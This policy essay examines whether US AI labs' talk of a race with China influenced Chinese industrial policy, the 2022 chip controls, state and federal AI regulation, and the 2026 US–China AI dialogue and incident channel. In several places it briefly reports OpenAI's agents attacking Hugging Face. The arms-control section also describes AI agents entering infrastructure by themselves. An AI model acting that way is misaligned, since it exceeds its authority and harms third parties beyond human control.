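In December 2025 Trump announced that he would also let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip. Beijing limited imports to favour its own chipmakers and continued to support domestic hardware. By March 2026, according to Sun, Alibaba had shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. Zhipu had adapted its models to run on chips from Huawei and Cambricon because public contracts effectively required it.

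So easing the controls didn't weaken China's drive for self-reliance, and simple mirroring fails as an explanation. But this doesn't show that the controls never mattered. A buyer whose supplier has cut it off once will look for another, even if the first resumes sales. Nvidia's Chinese customers had seen the H20 allowed, blocked and allowed again within a few months, and then heard a cabinet member call their dependence the aim. The United States was also still withholding its best chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines, so Chinese officials may have seen the renewed sales as only a slight loosening of US control.

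In September 2025, China was discouraging purchases from Nvidia while asking for looser limits on the memory that Huawei's chips need. It welcomed relief that would help a Chinese company make chips, and restricted relief that would help an American company sell them. This selectiveness is easier to explain if China was following its own industrial plan than if it was simply reacting to hostility.

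Huang's success also complicates the usual story about company talk, because Nvidia is the clearest case of a company changing American chip policy, and the change loosened the controls. As recently as March 2025, when the administration asked for advice on its AI plan, no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China access to leading American chips.

### From the labs' ideas to the October 2022 controls

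Even if chip controls have influenced Chinese policy more than any speech has, the labs could still bear some responsibility, provided their ideas helped produce the controls. The argument that they did centers on a small number of people.

Triolo traces the chip controls to compute governance (controlling AI by restricting hardware) and to the idea of a "choke point", a technology that a rival can't easily get elsewhere. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report whose contributors included Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark, drew attention to computing power as a key factor. Clark worked for OpenAI, so a frontier lab was involved in this thinking early on. The report covered misuse of AI in general, and by Triolo's account the focus moved to China in 2021 and 2022.

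CSET, the Georgetown research centre, promoted the argument that choke points could slow Chinese AI, with money from Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that the people to whom WIRED traced the controls had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Jason Matheny had also studied threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan both became technology advisers at the White House. Triolo writes that former CSET officials heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan singled out computing technologies in a speech in the autumn of 2022, and the controls followed in October.

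This is decent evidence that people familiar with the idea of AGI helped design the controls, but much weaker evidence that the idea was the reason for them. Someone who worried about human extinction while at Oxford could still recommend a chip ban because of hypersonic missiles. Chhabra later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, but he joined the lab after working in government, so his career doesn't show that Anthropic influenced him in 2022.

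Triolo says that some of these ideas came indirectly from Nick Bostrom's paper on openness in AI. But in a passage Triolo quotes in a note, Bostrom judged that a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage from a breakthrough in algorithms than from controlling most of the world's computing power. That judgment is a reason to worry more about leaks and stolen research than about chips.

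The ordinary military explanation is strong. The rule's title refers to supercomputers, and its defenders argued that China could use advanced chips to model weapons. They also cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. Triolo thinks American officials misunderstood that policy, but their military concerns could still have been sincere.

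Phenomenal World recounts the history of the chip export controls without mentioning AGI. In its account, the first Trump administration decided in 2017 that China's economic rise was a military threat, then imposed tariffs and restrictions on Huawei and ZTE. The pandemic made US officials anxious about supply chains, Congress funded American chip factories in August 2022, and the export controls followed two months later. Each step led fairly naturally to the next.

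The scope of the controls fits the AGI explanation a little better. They covered sales to all of China, not just to buyers with military links, as one would expect if officials feared that any well-equipped Chinese lab might train a very powerful model. But officials who believed that every Chinese company would share its chips with the army would have written the same rule, so the text doesn't show which worry mattered more.

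Transformer says that the Biden administration's policy was "partly driven" by concern about AGI. But by its own account, key officials became much more worried about AGI after ChatGPT, which came out after the controls. The claim is therefore more plausible for later measures. The administration changed the performance limits on chips, added many Chinese companies to its blacklist, and in January 2025 set out a framework for controlling where advanced chips could go worldwide. By then the labs were openly taking part in the policy debate. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep strict controls, a month before the administration blocked the H20. In May, Clark, who was by then at Anthropic, said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute".

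People who took AGI seriously probably helped design the 2022 chip controls, though the controls might well have happened without them, perhaps later or in a narrower form. Company talk of a race had even less influence, since some of the important ideas came from academics and think tanks, and their early versions were not about a race with China.

### The powerful models of 2026

AI progress became harder for Beijing to ignore in 2026, after Claude Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If visible progress affects Chinese policy, that policy should have changed in response to these events.

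Advances in AI models have certainly changed what senior Chinese figures say. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited Mythos in September as a sign that cyber conflict had entered a new stage, and *Qiushi* warned in November of an intelligence explosion. The danger was already evident from the models themselves, without American executives having to explain it.

Changes in actual policy are harder to find. In July, Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. They could have been reacting to what such models can now do. But according to Hu Dingkun's column, the United States had put export controls on two Anthropic models in June, so the regulators may have been copying Washington or preparing to retaliate. Here too, the technology and the American response to it came at almost the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

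No known Chinese regulation cites the attack on Hugging Face as its reason. This is only weak evidence that the attack had no effect. The 2017 plan came 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee, and a rule that took as long would appear in late 2027. Chinese leaders might also draw opposite lessons from the same event. Chen called for both more control over risks and more research on chips and algorithms in one article.

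### How far the causes can be separated

The causes of Chinese policy before 2022 are fairly easy to separate. American AI companies had said little in public about a race with China, yet Beijing launched the 863 technology programme, set up a chip fund and wrote a national AI plan. Foreign programmes and demonstrations made those efforts more urgent, and Chinese leaders decided what to spend the money on.

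Chip controls, new AI models and race talk all increased together after 2022, so timing does little to show which of them moved Chinese policy. The best remaining test is to ask what each cause alone would lead China to do. Losing access to chips explains why Beijing pays companies to use domestic ones, and its economic aims explain the emphasis on factories and public services. Fear of losing a winner-take-all race would explain a crash programme to build AGI, but there is no public sign of one. This is the main reason to think that company talk has had little direct effect on Chinese policy.

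Race talk may have had some effect by changing how Chinese officials interpreted the chip controls, so that a measure Washington defended as military caution looked to them like an attempt to hold China back permanently. Triolo is certain that officials in Beijing know the argument about decisive strategic advantage, though in 2025 he doubted that they had thought through its implications. This effect would make China's response somewhat harsher without changing its form, and nobody outside the Chinese government could separate it from the effect of the controls themselves.

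## Whether race talk has displaced safety rules and cooperation

Race talk could do harm even if the Chinese government ignored it. If American legislators reject a safety rule because they fear falling behind China, the US loses that rule's protection regardless of what China was planning. This claim is separate from the claim that race talk is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it is somewhat easier to check because votes and summits leave public records.

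### The Regulation Sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, makes the charge at length in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He doesn't argue about whether the race is real. He takes national security as the goal and asks whether fewer rules would serve it, which he thinks requires three things to be true:

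1. Extra speed gives a country a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down a good deal.
3. The country gains more security from the speed than it loses by leaving dangerous AI unsupervised.

Against the first, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is compatible with estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind, since a model can score nearly as well as a rival released half a year earlier. Both measures suggest a short lead, but that doesn't settle the matter in Abiri's favour. David Sacks thought the American lead was six to nine months and concluded that every month counted. A rule that causes a three-month delay seems more harmful to someone with a six-month lead than to someone with a five-year lead.

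A lot therefore depends on how much the rules slow companies down. Abiri argues that well-designed rules can help companies by clarifying what they are liable for. Much of the research he cites is about environmental law, including a review that found such laws generally have small effects on competitiveness. AI could be different, because a lab that must test a model for three months before release will release it three months later. But the delay might reduce the lead over China only slightly, since Chinese labs learn so much from the models that American labs release. A duty to report accidents would reduce it even less. Slogans about beating China rarely reflect the difference between rules that take months to satisfy and rules that take a few hours.

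On the third point, Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation worse in the near term, to help small groups make biological weapons later, and eventually to leave governments with AI they can't control. American rules don't bind Chinese labs, but some of the danger that Abiri wants rules for comes from American ones. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that "any SI-based attack" comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) His claim about the source of attacks was false, because OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

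Abiri's title also implies that China is deregulating, but his evidence for that is weaker. In July 2023 Chinese regulators issued their first rules for generative AI, after dropping the draft's blanket requirement for advance licensing and its unrealistic demand that everything a model produced be accurate. Reuters judged the final version "far less onerous". The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. But the regulators kept security assessments, algorithm registration and controls on political content.

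Abiri admits that the evidence from Beijing is circumstantial, because officials there deliberate in private. The dates don't suggest that American labs were responsible either. In mid-2023 OpenAI was still proposing an international inspectorate, and the essays that did most to spread the winner-take-all framing came out a year later. When race talk was most intense, Chinese regulators were adding rules, such as a requirement from September 2025 to label AI-generated content. The argument that race talk has weakened regulation therefore applies mainly to the United States.

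### SB 1047 and the state laws

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first American proposal to make AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that opposed the bill and warned it would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already written in an essay against safety regulation that the single greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance.

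The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. None of the reasons he gave had to do with China. He may have had others he didn't state, and he certainly knew that AI companies were important to California's economy. Still, if race talk led to the veto, it is unclear why he didn't use the argument when it was available and popular.

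The next campaign was national. In March 2025, OpenAI told the Trump administration that state laws could "undermine" national security, and asked for voluntary cooperation with the federal government instead. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

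That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Arbel and Tokson report that the head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and that advertisements for it warned against letting China get the upper hand. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians, and appeals to competition with China didn't change their minds.

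Two states then enacted AI safety laws. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and later that month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which is similar to California's law.

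SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 would have been. SB 1047 would have required testing and outside audits, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. Opponents of regulation may therefore have got most of what they wanted, even though SB 53 passed. But China was only one of their arguments. They also said that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups, discourage companies from sharing their models and punish developers for what their customers did, and any of these arguments could have persuaded legislators who weren't thinking about China.

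Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 also shows that a company can warn about China and support regulation at the same time. Abiri has some reason to quote Anthropic, alongside OpenAI and Google, as an example of the industry's appeals to national rivalry. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, and in a 2025 submission Anthropic urged the government to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers" to deploying AI quickly. But in the same submission, Anthropic asked for a government able to assess any powerful AI system rapidly. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also combined the two ideas when he presented a plan for AI legislation in 2023. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party might "set the rules of the game for AI" if America didn't. Congress passed no such legislation, so the argument from rivalry didn't guarantee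 success for either supporters or opponents of rules.

American Edge spent money telling voters about the China argument, so it would help to know whether the argument changes their minds. The study Falcucci cited is only indirect evidence. It found that negative descriptions of an adversary made people more reluctant to cooperate with it, but people who don't want to work with Beijing could still want strict rules for OpenAI.

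### Federal policy

Race talk has had more success in Washington. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report basic safety information. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks said it showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

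Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 can't have been the reason. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to revoke it, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race with China is central to the administration's deregulation, and the AI Action Plan's title, "Winning the Race", supports them. But they also report that the plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal framework for managing AI risks. Those changes have no obvious connection with China. An administration with these views would probably have cut AI rules even without talk of a race, though it might have had more trouble defending the cuts.

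The race argument appears to have helped shape military policy, not just justify a decision officials had already made for other reasons. When Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its users intend. Hegseth acknowledged a safety problem and said competition mattered more, which is the reasoning Abiri criticises. That reasoning depends entirely on having a rival, because a country with no enemies would have little reason to field a weapon it couldn't fully control.

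Arbel and Tokson believe that without the race with China, labs would balance safety and speed better, if only to avoid lawsuits. They suggest that the race may sometimes be a "convenient alibi" for labs that neglect safety. They are probably too optimistic, because OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google.

By late 2026 some of the people who had done most to promote the race were talking about its dangers. In 2025 Alexandr Wang had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI War". On 22 November 2026 Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying that humans should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.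 Wang's earlier warnings about China evidently did not stop him from worrying about control of AI, or stop Ansari from calling for a ban.

Frudd reports that Trump said the same week that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". This financial objection suggests that the main obstacle to strict federal rules could remain even if fear of China disappeared.

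### Talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The effect of race talk on cooperation with China is harder to judge, partly because there was little official cooperation on AI to begin with.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold the two governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
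| 19 November 2024 | A US congressional commission recommends a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes an AI plan that aims for "global dominance" |
| Spring 2026 | Conservatives attack Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with Chinese scientists |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to start government talks on AI |
| September 2026 | The two governments hold an AI dialogue and agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
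| 16 November 2026 | The United States tightens its limits on China's access to AI chips |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree on human involvement in military decisions |

The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the Biden administration left office without a second round of talks. The nuclear statement achieved more, but it committed the two countries to little they weren't already doing, since neither was known to be considering letting AI launch its missiles. The call for an AGI Manhattan Project came three days later, from people who don't make policy.

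The complaint in Shanghai that the AI Action Plan had hurt Chinese advocates of safeguards has an American counterpart. In the spring of 2026, critics attacked Sanders after he called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer, they accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

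Bessent joined in, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. But at about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in charge of the American side, and he later led them. His public attack on cooperation was therefore a poor guide to what he was willing to do, and would have misled a Chinese official who took it at face value. People with less power than a treasury secretary may take such attacks more seriously. A senator can dismiss an accusation of helping Chinese propaganda more easily than a young researcher who needs a security clearance or a visa.

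### What the 2026 talks produced

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The chip controls were not discussed, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within their trade negotiations, since officials had already met about AI in Geneva two years earlier.

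Trump and Xi approved the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington that week, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay and Beijing's angry replies to it. The two governments described it slightly differently. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

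The new name could cause misunderstanding. When Bessent talks about "the SI race", he means competition in AI generally, including the sale of chatbots. Someone in Beijing who knows the older meaning of superintelligence could easily conclude that the US government has declared a race to build it. Americans have misunderstood the Chinese term for AGI in a similar way.

In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). If both governments keep to it, the agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons did, because armies use AI every day to choose targets for drones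 and artillery, whereas none has ever fired a nuclear weapon on AI's advice.

The 2026 commitment is weaker on paper, though. Both governments published the 2024 commitment in their accounts of the meeting, but VOA found that the 2026 one was not in any written statement. In the Chinese account, Xi says that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports from Xinhua. That account doesn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Meanwhile,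 Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American armed forces' use of AI and drones.

The incident channel is also unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count as an incident. Without an agreed answer, each side can decide after the event that it had no duty to alert the other.

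The next round of the dialogue was supposed to settle some of this. United Daily News reported that officials had set it for 27 November and that preparations were under way in the trade talks led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Neither government is known to have said whether it took place or what it produced.

### Whether cooperation fell when race talk rose

If race talk displaced cooperation, official contacts should have been fewest when the talk was loudest. The record fits this pattern only for 2025. The Action Plan and the "AI War" advertisement came out that year, and the two governments held no official AI dialogue between the Geneva talks and September 2026. But a new US president had also taken office and started a trade war with China, which would have made talks about almost anything harder.

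In 2026 race talk and cooperation increased together. The day after he returned from Shenzhen, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". He and Bessent talk about a finish line constantly and were still willing to make an agreement, or at least to announce one. This contradicts a literal reading of Arbel and Tokson's claim in May that cooperation on safety standards and agreements on military AI were not "conceivable if the only question is who crosses the finish line first".

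The general state of US–China relations better explains the timing. The Shenzhen summit was the leaders' third meeting of the year, and they had extended their trade truce until January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks both sides want easy successes to build trust and that farm trade is easier than AI. The AI dialogue developed within the trade negotiations, so it would probably suffer if they failed, even if the head of every American AI lab stopped talking about China.

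The critics have a stronger argument about what the two governments have agreed to, because a hotline, a promise to keep humans involved in military operations, and talks about risks don't slow down anyone's research. The chip controls, which China cares about most, stayed off the agenda in September, and Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent explicitly separated safety from "the SI race", in which he said America "must stay ahead". So race talk may leave room only for cooperation that doesn't slow research.

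This would matter a great deal for Amodei's plan to pace AI development. But race talk isn't the only obstacle, since even a government that trusted its rival's intentions would want to verify a slowdown. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks a treaty resembling arms control is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks. If he is right, warnings that China is about to overtake the US make talks harder by weakening that confidence, and the labs' race talk has mostly consisted of such warnings.

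### Fear and arms control

Defenders of race talk reply that fear brought the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate during the Cold War. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. The following year the two governments set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in 1972 they signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles. On this view, leaders who think AI is just another industry will never negotiate about it, so alarming them does some good.

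Fear can push governments toward an arms race or toward cooperation, depending on what they are afraid of. In the late 1950s, the missile gap made Americans afraid of falling behind the Soviet Union, and they rushed to build missiles. Within about five years, the Cuban crisis had made both governments afraid of a war that would destroy them, so they started talking to each other.

The assurance game described earlier shows why. Restraint was the better choice there as long as the chance *p* that the other side would race was below 1/3, and fear of being left behind lowered that limit to 1/9. Fear of a shared disaster raises the limit, because it makes a race between both sides look worse. If it lowers the payoff from such a race from 2 to 0.5, racing is worth 3 − 2.5*p* on average and restraint is worth 4 − 4*p*, so restraint is the better choice as long as *p* is below 2/3. A speech that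 raises both fears could push a government either way.

With AI, this second fear is a weaker reason for one side to hold back alone, because a single racer might be enough to cause the disaster, but it is still a good reason to want a deal.

The arms control record is also less encouraging than the reply makes it sound. Negotiations began only after a crisis that the two sides were lucky to survive, and the superpowers kept adding warheads until the mid-1980s. The treaties made the rivalry more predictable long before they shrank the arsenals. The 2026 agreements seem similar to the 1963 hotline, which was useful but did not reduce the number of missiles.

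The fear behind the incident channel seems to be mostly the second kind. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the example of AI agents that get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by themselves. The government responsible would need some way to convince the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July of that year, which showed that this could happen. The attack can't explain why the talks began, since Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold them, but it gave the negotiators something specific to discuss. Race talk gave them nothing comparable, because a warning that China may win doesn't suggest anything for American and Chinese officials to agree on.

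In an article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November 2026, Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared practices would fall far short of a shared rule. But if both countries required the same tests, neither would lose ground to the other by testing, and an American lobbyist could no longer argue that a rule like SB 1047 would let China take the lead.
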